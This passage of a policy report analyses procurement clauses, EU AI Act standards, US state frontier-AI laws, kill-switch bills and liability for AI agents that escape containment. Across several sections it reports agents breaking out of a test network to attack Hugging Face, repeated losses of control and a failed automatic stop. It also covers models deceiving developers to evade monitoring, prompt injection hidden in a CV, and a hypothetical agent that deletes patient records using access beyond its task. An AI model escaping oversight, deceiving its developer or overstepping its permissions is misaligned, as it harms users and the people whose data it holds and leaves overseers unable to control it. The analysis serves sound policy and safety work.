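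The strongest deterrent may be the False Claims Act rather than the clause itself. Under the Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations about its cybersecurity. It had reported a score of 104 out of 110 for its use of NIST controls, and an outside consultant later put the score at minus 142. A specific containment requirement would allow the same comparison between a seller's claims about an agent and an outside assessment. If the seller had promised only "reasonable safeguards", the government would have far more trouble proving the statement false.

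### Is purchasing a good way to set a minimum?

Speed is a strong argument for setting containment requirements through the GSA Schedule. GSA went from a first draft to a clause in force in a little over seven months, and it can revise the Schedule's terms several times a year. NIST opened its overlay project in July 2025 and had not published a draft of the agent volume about 15 months later.

The government also has considerable buying power. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) note in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft reached developers and service providers with no direct government contract, because its requirements passed down the supply chain. In April, the law firm Bradley (2026) expected existing Schedule holders to have 60 days to accept the clause or risk losing their contracts. The timetable later slipped, and GSA planned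 to add the clause to the Schedule on 6 November. Few sellers would give up the whole Schedule over one clause, but a large AI developer with mostly private customers could decline to sell a product if it found the terms too onerous.

Sellers did win changes. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause covers only subcontractors that handle government data. That limit is sensible for a data clause and would also work for many containment duties, since a company that hosts the sandbox usually handles the data inside it. But a company that supplies only the sandbox software may never handle the data, and a flaw in its product could still let an agent out. A containment rule with the same limit would not cover that company, so the main seller would have to obtain evidence about the software another way.

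The clause would be hardest on small sellers. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to phase it in and reduce burdens that it thought could be disproportionate. As a rough guide to the possible cost, the Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment at the middle level of its certification programme would cost a small company about $105,000, before any spending on safeguards. A firm with one $200,000 order could not afford that. It could instead run its agent in a large cloud provider's sandbox and rely on that provider's assessment, which would be cheaper but would make the market more dependent on a few hosts.

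A contract can also make immature advice compulsory. Pillsbury urged institutions to take part in NIST's work early, before the standards influence procurement requirements. In 2003, NIST advised organisations to require complicated passwords and regular changes. Many made this compulsory, and users chose predictable passwords in response. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but the old rules stayed in company policies for years. A containment rule that named a particular kind of sandbox could last just as long after better ones appeared.

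OMB has recently moved in the other direction. In Memorandum M-26-05, it withdrew a government-wide requirement for software sellers to attest that they followed secure development practices, because it said the requirement put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still ask for the attestation. OMB's criticism has some merit, since a signed form shows little about the software. But it applies less to a test in which someone tries to move dummy records past the barrier, because the test produces evidence of whether the barrier works.

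Outside checks can also begin long after a rule takes effect. NIST published its controls for sensitive information on contractors' systems in 2015, and defence contractors had to apply them by the end of 2017, with compliance largely self-reported. The Pentagon started to phase in its certification programme only in November 2025. If agents followed the same timetable, the clause would be in force long before anyone checked compliance. A shorter rule with a test from the start would be better.

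A buyer that wants an air gap needs a model it can run on its own machines, and an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, is often the practical choice. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected that the June draft might exclude open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for those that publish only their weights. There may be good security reasons for this distinction, but it narrows the choice of models for an agency that wants to cut its agent off from the internet.

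Purchasing seems a good place to start, provided that agencies begin with the agents that could do the most damage. They could require a tested barrier for an agent with access to personal records or write access to a public service, and ask much less of one that summarises public documents. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that some commenters were relieved to have a final clause but still worried about how it would work in practice. Trying containment terms in a few orders first would show which terms sellers can meet and officials can check.

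### Other governments

Singapore has more specific rules, though they are not purchasing terms. GovTech Singapore's *Generative AI* sets out numbered security controls for government systems. One concerns whether a model's hosting environment is permitted for the classification of the data it processes, because the wrong environment could let an attacker extract classified data. Another requires agencies to use approved file formats for models they host themselves, because an unsafe format could let an attacker run code.

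The file-format control names two default formats, and an agency that wants to depart from the basic controls must submit its proposal to a central AI group. This avoids the weakness of controls that let each provider fill in the details. But the controls bind the seller only if an agency puts them in the contract. A rule about where a model may run also does not limit what an agent may access from there.

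European public buyers can use voluntary model clauses for high-risk AI, which follow the EU AI Act in requiring human oversight and a way to stop the system. These clauses are more explicit about shutdown than any GSA clauses that Wiley or Will reports. They don't include an egress rule or a test from inside the barrier, so a European permits office would have to write those terms itself.

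## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European model clauses take their terms on oversight and stopping from the EU AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024. The Act binds sellers even if a buyer asks for nothing. It describes the result a system must achieve and leaves standards bodies to work out how, so a European minimum for containment would mostly have to come from those bodies.

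### How a standard gets legal force

The EU has regulated many products this way since the 1980s. Its toy safety law prohibits choking risks in toys for small children. Under a European standard, a loose part is too small if it fits inside a small test cylinder. Toymakers don't have to use this test, but if a toy passes it, the authorities presume that the toy meets that part of the law. A company that uses its own method has to show that the method is good enough.

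Article 40 of the AI Act works in the same way. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write a standard. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. Companies that follow it are presumed to conform with the duties it covers. The EU AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, calls standards "compliance tools".

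A harmonised standard could turn the legal requirement for appropriate cybersecurity into a rule on an agent's outbound network traffic, with a test that the seller or an assessor could run. No such standard exists yet.

### What Article 15 requires

The Act's main technical duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in listed areas such as recruitment, education and credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

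Article 15(4) requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems, and mentions fail-safe plans as one solution. Article 15(5) requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. Other articles require automatic logs and a way for a person to stop the system. The Act therefore covers monitoring and shutdown fairly directly, but a seller has to infer from the word "appropriate" whether its agent needs a sandbox or an egress rule.

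These duties were due to apply from August 2026. With the standards running late, the EU postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

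Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption is more reasonable for a machine that stays the same for ten years than for an agent, which may get a new model every few months. The agent's seller will have a strong incentive to call each replacement a minor update.

### What the draft standards contain

prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in May 2026, is the standard meant to support paragraph 5. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers attacks that poison training data or model components, mislead a model with crafted inputs, extract confidential information or exploit flaws in the model. For most of these, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. Its testing chapter has sections on red-team exercises and acceptance criteria. The draft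 also covers planted instructions, listed as "indirect prompt injection", so an assessor could gain a useful test of whether such instructions can redirect an agent.

The draft is less promising on isolation. None of its headings mentions isolation, sandboxes, permissions or outgoing connections. Its definition of a "control" includes measures that contain the consequences of an attack, so an isolation rule could count as one. But the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, and network separation is a conventional safeguard. It also concentrates on outside attackers, so it is a poor fit for an agent that leaves its test environment without being told to. The section on threats to generative models, which include the language models inside most agents, is about a page long.

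Two other drafts could help indirectly, though neither is primarily about barriers. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers how a provider manages risk, and CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, which would help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did. None of the drafts gives a presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC publish a final version and the Commission cites it.

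ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has come closer to an isolation requirement. The UK government intended its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as the basis for a global ETSI standard on baseline security, and ETSI has since published one, EN 304 223. It tells developers to keep separate environments for development and to enforce the separation with technical controls. It also says an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. An assessor could test this by listing the agent's permissions and asking the seller to justify each one. But the standard doesn't specify how strong the separation must be. The Commission also hasn't cited it under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of conformity.

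### The Code of Practice on containing models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Article 55 covers the most capable of these models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

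No harmonised standard covers Article 55 yet, so developers can rely on a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the Commission. The Code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may show compliance by other appropriate means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Signatories write their own safety framework, as US state laws also require, but they must show the AI Office an unredacted version.

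The security commitment in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* addresses risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". An appendix on insider threats treats the model itself as a possible insider. Signatories must put in place "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation" to reduce the risk that a model copies its own parameters outside the company's control.

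This is the most explicit isolation requirement in the EU's rules for AI, and an assessor could check part of it by asking to see the virtual machine. But the Code doesn't specify what the sandbox must block or whether anyone must test it by trying to escape. The stated aim is also narrow. A sandbox could stop a model from copying out its own parameters, which are very large files, and still let it send the small amounts of data needed to attack another company's computers.

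Other parts of the Code help fill that gap. It lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess, and signatories promise to proceed with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. It also says its terms should be read in light of their purpose. A signatory that tested a dangerous model behind a weak barrier would therefore have trouble arguing that it had kept its commitments merely because the model's parameters did not leak.

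The security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This exemption should not apply to the sandbox requirement. It makes sense for theft, since a thief has little reason to steal a model when a better one is free, but a model doesn't become easier to contain because a stronger one is available elsewhere. The exemption will also cover more models as the freely available ones improve.

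Signatories may also replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, if they justify the choice in a report to the AI Office. This flexibility is useful because a virtual machine may not be the best barrier in three years, but it requires someone at the AI Office who can judge the alternative. The Code expects independent security reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate, and a company is unlikely to admit that its expertise is inadequate.

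### Do the rules reach laboratory tests?

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Office used its powers for the first time by asking leading developers for information, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI must remain under human direction* that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

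Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to such incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing unreleased models. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase is hard to apply to a test that the developer meant to keep inside a closed network. The Code, by contrast, covers a model's whole life, including its development. Signatories promised to follow it, but it is voluntary and can't extend the law.

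Incident reporting raises a similar problem. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about that incident. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it filed no formal report on a later one, and the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Commission could fix this fairly easily by stating that any unauthorised entry into an outside system is reportable.

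### A recruitment agent

Suppose a software company sells an agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and emails invitations to interview. It runs on another firm's model, which is powerful enough to fall under Article 55. An employer connects the agent to its personnel system. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk area, so the agent is high-risk, and from December 2027 the software company, the model's developer and the employer will each have to show that they meet their obligations under the Act.

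| Organisation | What it must show | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | It has assessed and reduced systemic risks, secured the model and given the software company the documentation it needs | The AI Office |
| Software company | The agent meets the rules on risk management, logs, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity | The company itself before sale; a national authority can inspect later |
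| Employer | It follows the instructions, assigns a competent person to oversee the agent, monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months | Usually nobody, unless a national authority investigates |

The software company assesses its own product. It prepares the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the agent in an EU database. It does not need a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government to assess products. Among the listed areas, only some biometric systems need one. AI built into a product such as a medical device follows that product's own procedure, which often involves an outside body.

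The software company can't rely on the developer's sandbox either. The Code's security chapter covers models but not the systems other companies build with them, so the developer's virtual machine protects only the developer's laboratory. The software company has to limit what the agent can reach in the employer's personnel system. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the software company needs, and that agreement is a good place to settle which firm supplies each part of the barrier.

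Now suppose the agent emails the whole list of candidates to one applicant. If the applicant had hidden an instruction in a CV, an unauthorised third party altered the agent's behaviour, so paragraph 5 of Article 15 applies. An assessor could repeat the attack with invented candidates. If the agent simply misread a request, there was no attacker, and the case falls under the vaguer duty to be resilient to errors. The candidates suffer the same harm either way. A limit on how many records the agent can send would protect them in both cases, but nothing in the Act specifically requires one. (Whether they could recover money is partly a matter for the EU's Product Liability Directive.)

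The company could seek more outside scrutiny by joining a regulatory sandbox, which the Act requires member states to set up. The supervising authority provides written proof of what took place. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) note in *KNOX* that the rules don't specify a technical mechanism for this, and they built a prototype. It runs an agent inside protected hardware and blocks any action that isn't on a list of what the task permits. It also produces a signed record that several regulators can check without seeing the model's parameters, which added less than 1% to the running time. The prototype uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with the law, so its legal verdicts deserve some caution. Its record of which tools the agent used would still be much better evidence than a seller's description.

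### A general office agent

If the same company instead sells a general office agent that manages email, edits files and runs small programs, most of these duties don't apply, because the agent's intended purpose isn't on the high-risk list. The company doesn't have to meet Article 15, keep the required logs, design for human oversight, sign a declaration or register the product. The employer doesn't have the duties of a user of a high-risk system.

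A few obligations remain, though none was written with agents in mind. The company must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The model developer's duties don't change, because they depend on the model. Data protection law still requires security for personal data, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027, will set security requirements for many software products.

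The office agent may well need stronger containment than the recruitment agent, since it can read all of an employee's email and run code. But the Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, so it has the same weakness as the US government's "high-impact" category. A European permits office could buy a coding agent that has write access to a public website but is not covered by Article 15.

The classification can also change after the sale. If the employer starts using the office agent to rank job applicants, the employer has changed the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and can take on the legal duties of a provider. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. Buyers of general agents should read them before giving an agent new work.

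### Is it a good method?

The EU AI Act has more legal force than guidance or a purchasing clause. Latham & Watkins put the maximum fine for failing to report incidents at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand access to a model or order its recall.

The draft cybersecurity standard lets a provider use an alternative if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, provided it justifies this in the technical documentation. A company with a better barrier than a virtual machine could adopt it without waiting for the EU to amend a law.

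The drawback is that standards take a long time to write. The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023, and the cybersecurity draft went to public comment three years later, whereas GSA's clause took about seven months. CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that they would skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the public consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version. This is probably reasonable for a late standard, but if a reviewer points out that the draft doesn't cover isolation, the first edition could still be published without it.

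The deeper difficulty is deciding how much risk is acceptable. As noted earlier, attacks on one of Anthropic's models succeeded 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An engineer can measure that rate, but whether it is low enough for an agent that holds job applicants' records is a political judgement. If a standard sets the threshold, a private committee, usually with strong industry representation, makes that judgement for the public; otherwise, each seller makes its own. The public can't easily follow the debate, since DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German edition of the cybersecurity draft, costs at least €149.80.

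The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, and in some circumstances it can write "common specifications" itself, which bring the same presumption of conformity. It could use them to define what outcome is tolerable, such as how many records may leave before the system stops an agent, and let the standards committees design the tests. That would take expertise the Commission is still building. Agence Europe reported before the enforcement powers took effect that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, while the experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter wanted 100 in its safety unit. The Commission has described its regulatory thinking on agents as "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating their safety and security.

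## US laws on frontier developers

Three US states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks and follow them, as developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to do. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes one core template behind all three, and long passages of the laws are identical. None of them requires a developer to isolate its agents in any particular way.

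### What the laws require

The laws cover developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. None of the three laws covers a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model, so the company selling to the permits office may have no duties under them.

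SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, decides which capabilities are dangerous, reduces the risks, reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use, brings in outside assessors, updates the framework, protects unreleased models from theft, responds to incidents, governs the whole process, and manages the risks of using its own models internally.

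The last topic comes closest to containment because it includes the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". A laboratory would almost have to mention its barriers when discussing that risk, but the list does not include sandboxes, network access or shutdown.

The framework also has to cover only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The leak of 60,000 applicants' details from the permits office would be far too small to count.

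New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ from California's law mainly in their timing, level of detail and compliance checks.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" the ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
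| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes, renewed at least every two years | Yes, renewed at least every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
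| Outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalties in the table apply only to large ones. For a large developer, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Each state's attorney general decides whether to sue for these penalties, and people harmed by an agent can't bring their own claims under these laws.

### When an escape is reportable

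All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and a containment failure alone does not qualify. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again. The only other qualifying incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it.

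By this definition, the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable. It caused no known injuries, and the loss of five datasets falls far short of $1 billion in damage. The exception for tests might not protect OpenAI, because it was testing its agents' hacking ability, not their willingness to deceive it. But California would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and an agent that leaves by an unmonitored route hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

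The state laws have one advantage over the EU AI Act, which exempts most testing before a model goes on the market. Their definition of "frontier model" includes unreleased models, and developers must say whether an incident involved internal use. However, a developer can still lose control of hundreds of agents during internal use without having to report it.

New York's original definition of a "safety incident" was broader. Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act* says it included a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That definition would have fitted the break-in much better. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed this version in December 2025, after negotiating a replacement with lawmakers, and signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked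 Hugging Face less than four months later.

The replacement also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the replacement could make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. That is a fair point about paperwork, but New York could have kept a broader list of incidents without making companies write a second framework.

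New York can still fix some of this without another statute. The office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will run the RAISE Act may consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. It could probably use that power to ask for a report whenever an agent enters an outside system. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to that state's law each year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers it covers.

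### Holding developers to their own rules

Under this design the developer chooses the safeguards, and the state can penalise it for failing to publish or follow them, which is a real change from a voluntary commitment. California can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer breaks its published framework, compared with $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law it is using against OpenAI. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

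When a law holds developers to their own safety frameworks, a developer that makes a specific, strict promise can face more legal risk than one that makes a vague promise. Suppose two laboratories test equally dangerous models. One promises in its framework to run the tests on a network with no outside connection, with staff watching at all hours, while the other promises "isolation appropriate to the level of risk". Both then connect a test to the internet, leave it unattended overnight and lose control of an agent. The first laboratory has plainly broken its framework. The second will say that it judged the isolation appropriate at the time, and the state will have to prove otherwise without a standard to point to.

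The first laboratory can weaken its promise without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. New York's requirement to describe safeguards "in detail" should make the second laboratory's wording harder to defend, although a detailed description of a weak safeguard would still comply. This requirement may be the most useful difference among the three texts.

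Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, so readers may not see details such as the layout of a test network. Developers must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The main defence of this approach is that legislators can't specify methods that engineers are still developing. If SB 53 had named a particular sandbox in September 2025, that choice might already be out of date. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents SB 53 as a way to start with structured transparency and build the evidence for later regulation. Engineers can compare the published frameworks to see which barriers several laboratories have adopted. The first of the ten topics could then bring a future containment standard into the law, because every large developer would have to describe how it incorporates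 that standard or leave an obvious gap in its framework.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment. It calls the law "foundational but limited" and argues that the question for policymakers is whether disclosure can deal adequately with catastrophic risk.

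These laws may produce too little evidence to support a good standard. Most containment failures fall outside the definition of an incident. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries could be very informative about containment, but they are also confidential. California's figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI came from the Attorney General's investigation.

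Legislatures reasonably started with transparency in 2025, but they should go further. A law that requires developers to report every escape can still let them decide how to design the containment.

### What the Illinois audit adds

From 2028, Illinois SB 315 will require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they have substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has a similar requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

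The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so an auditor who hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

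An audit would help a lot with the first laboratory in the example. The auditor could inspect its test network for an outside connection and check the staff schedule against the promise of constant monitoring. At the second laboratory, the auditor could ask how staff decide what isolation is "appropriate" and whether they recorded their reasons, but would have no minimum standard to compare the answer with. Illinois also requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, so a conscientious auditor could describe a weak barrier even if the developer had broken no promise.

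### Bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026, would do more than any other bill to ensure that AI systems can be shut down. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write the rules. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. These penalties are a far stronger deterrent than anything in the state laws.

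The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, that the operator offers to others, and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to report incidents within 15 days, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably wouldn't have applied to it. The bill's text carries a drafting date of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, although news reports present the bill as a response to that incident. The early drafting may explain why the bill doesn't fit the incident, but the sponsors have had time to revise it since.

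The bill's definition of losing control is otherwise much broader than the states'. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* that it covers a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. Advocacy groups including the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI support the bill, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. More cosponsors from both parties joined in the autumn. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, the conservative critic Charles (2026) warned that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That overstates the power, which is for systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but companies would reasonably want a quick way to challenge an order.

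A more practical objection is that the switch may not work. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, and that their developer may not control every centre. In OpenAI's September incident, an alert reached staff within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff did not end the run by hand until hours later. A law that requires a shutdown capability should therefore require timed drills. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order on 18 September that at least tells state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Rand Paul blocked in the Senate in September, would leave the switch with the companies.

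The FRONTIER Act focuses on testing and disclosure. Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) introduced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it in two House committees. It would require risk frameworks, independent evaluation and incident reports, with duties that vary by the developer's size. The government could also issue emergency orders against a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer could seek a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

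That procedure addresses much of the "power grab" complaint. But the FRONTIER Act would also make its orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. This seems to conflict with the powers the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security, so Congress would have to reconcile the two bills before passing both.

The hardest dispute is over state law. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state rules for three years, and could have displaced all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency,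 audits and incident reporting. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, defends the bill as replacing a patchwork of state rules with clear, uniform standards.

On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones. The sponsors have not released matching bill text. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a floor, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting his own testing and audit bill. A floor is better for containment. The FRONTIER Act's independent evaluation might replace the Illinois audit without much loss, but a ceiling could stop New York from requiring reports of escapes even though no federal agency had yet decided to require them.

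An older Senate bill, from 2025, would give government testing a larger role. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a federal evaluation programme under the Energy Secretary that would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes loss of control and "scheming behavior", such as a model hiding what it can do.

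None of these bills had become law by early December. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before the session ends in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors must reintroduce them. He will have more influence by then, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, have elected him caucus chair.

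## Who pays when a purchased agent causes harm

Fines under the state and federal AI laws would go to governments, so anyone an agent harms has to seek compensation elsewhere. A victim may have a claim under a contract, in negligence or, in the EU, under a new directive on defective products.

Suppose a hospital pays a small software vendor $200,000 a year for an agent that schedules appointments. The agent runs on another company's model, and the vendor rents servers from a cloud host. The agent needs only the appointment calendar, but the vendor gave it an account with access to treatment records too, and the hospital's IT staff approved this to save time. While clearing duplicate bookings, the agent deletes 3,000 treatment records and referrals. It then attaches a list of 20,000 patients and their diagnoses to a reminder email for several hundred people.

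The hospital spends $1.5 million restoring records and notifying patients. One patient's referral is among those deleted, so doctors diagnose her cancer four months late. Thousands of other patients worry about who has read their diagnoses. A private scanning firm that depends on the hospital's referrals has empty appointments for a week and loses $80,000.

### What the contracts leave uncovered

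The hospital has a contract only with the vendor, and small vendors often copy their suppliers' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost data and lost profits. The limit applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract. If its own contract had the same clause, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 of its $1.5 million loss, or about 13%. The vendor would also argue that the clause excludes much of that loss as lost data.

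The vendor would do no better against its suppliers. If it paid the model company $60,000 and the host $25,000 over the year, similar caps would limit its recovery to $85,000, and it would probably get nothing because neither supplier clearly broke a promise. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, agrees in its customer agreement (2026) to take "reasonable and appropriate measures" to help customers secure their data. Customers must configure the services properly and are responsible for all activity under their accounts unless AWS's breach caused it. This division, which the industry calls "shared responsibility", is sensible in general because a host can't know what each customer's software is supposed to do. Here the host kept its customers' data separate and the agent used valid credentials, so the failure was on the vendor's side.

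Model companies divide responsibility in a similar way. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agent features "responsible for actions they take" and require them to provide oversight that suits the possible consequences. Anthropic leaves customers to decide when a person should review the model's output. This is fair to a supplier that doesn't choose the agent's permissions, but the hospital and the vendor may each have assumed that the other was reviewing the output.

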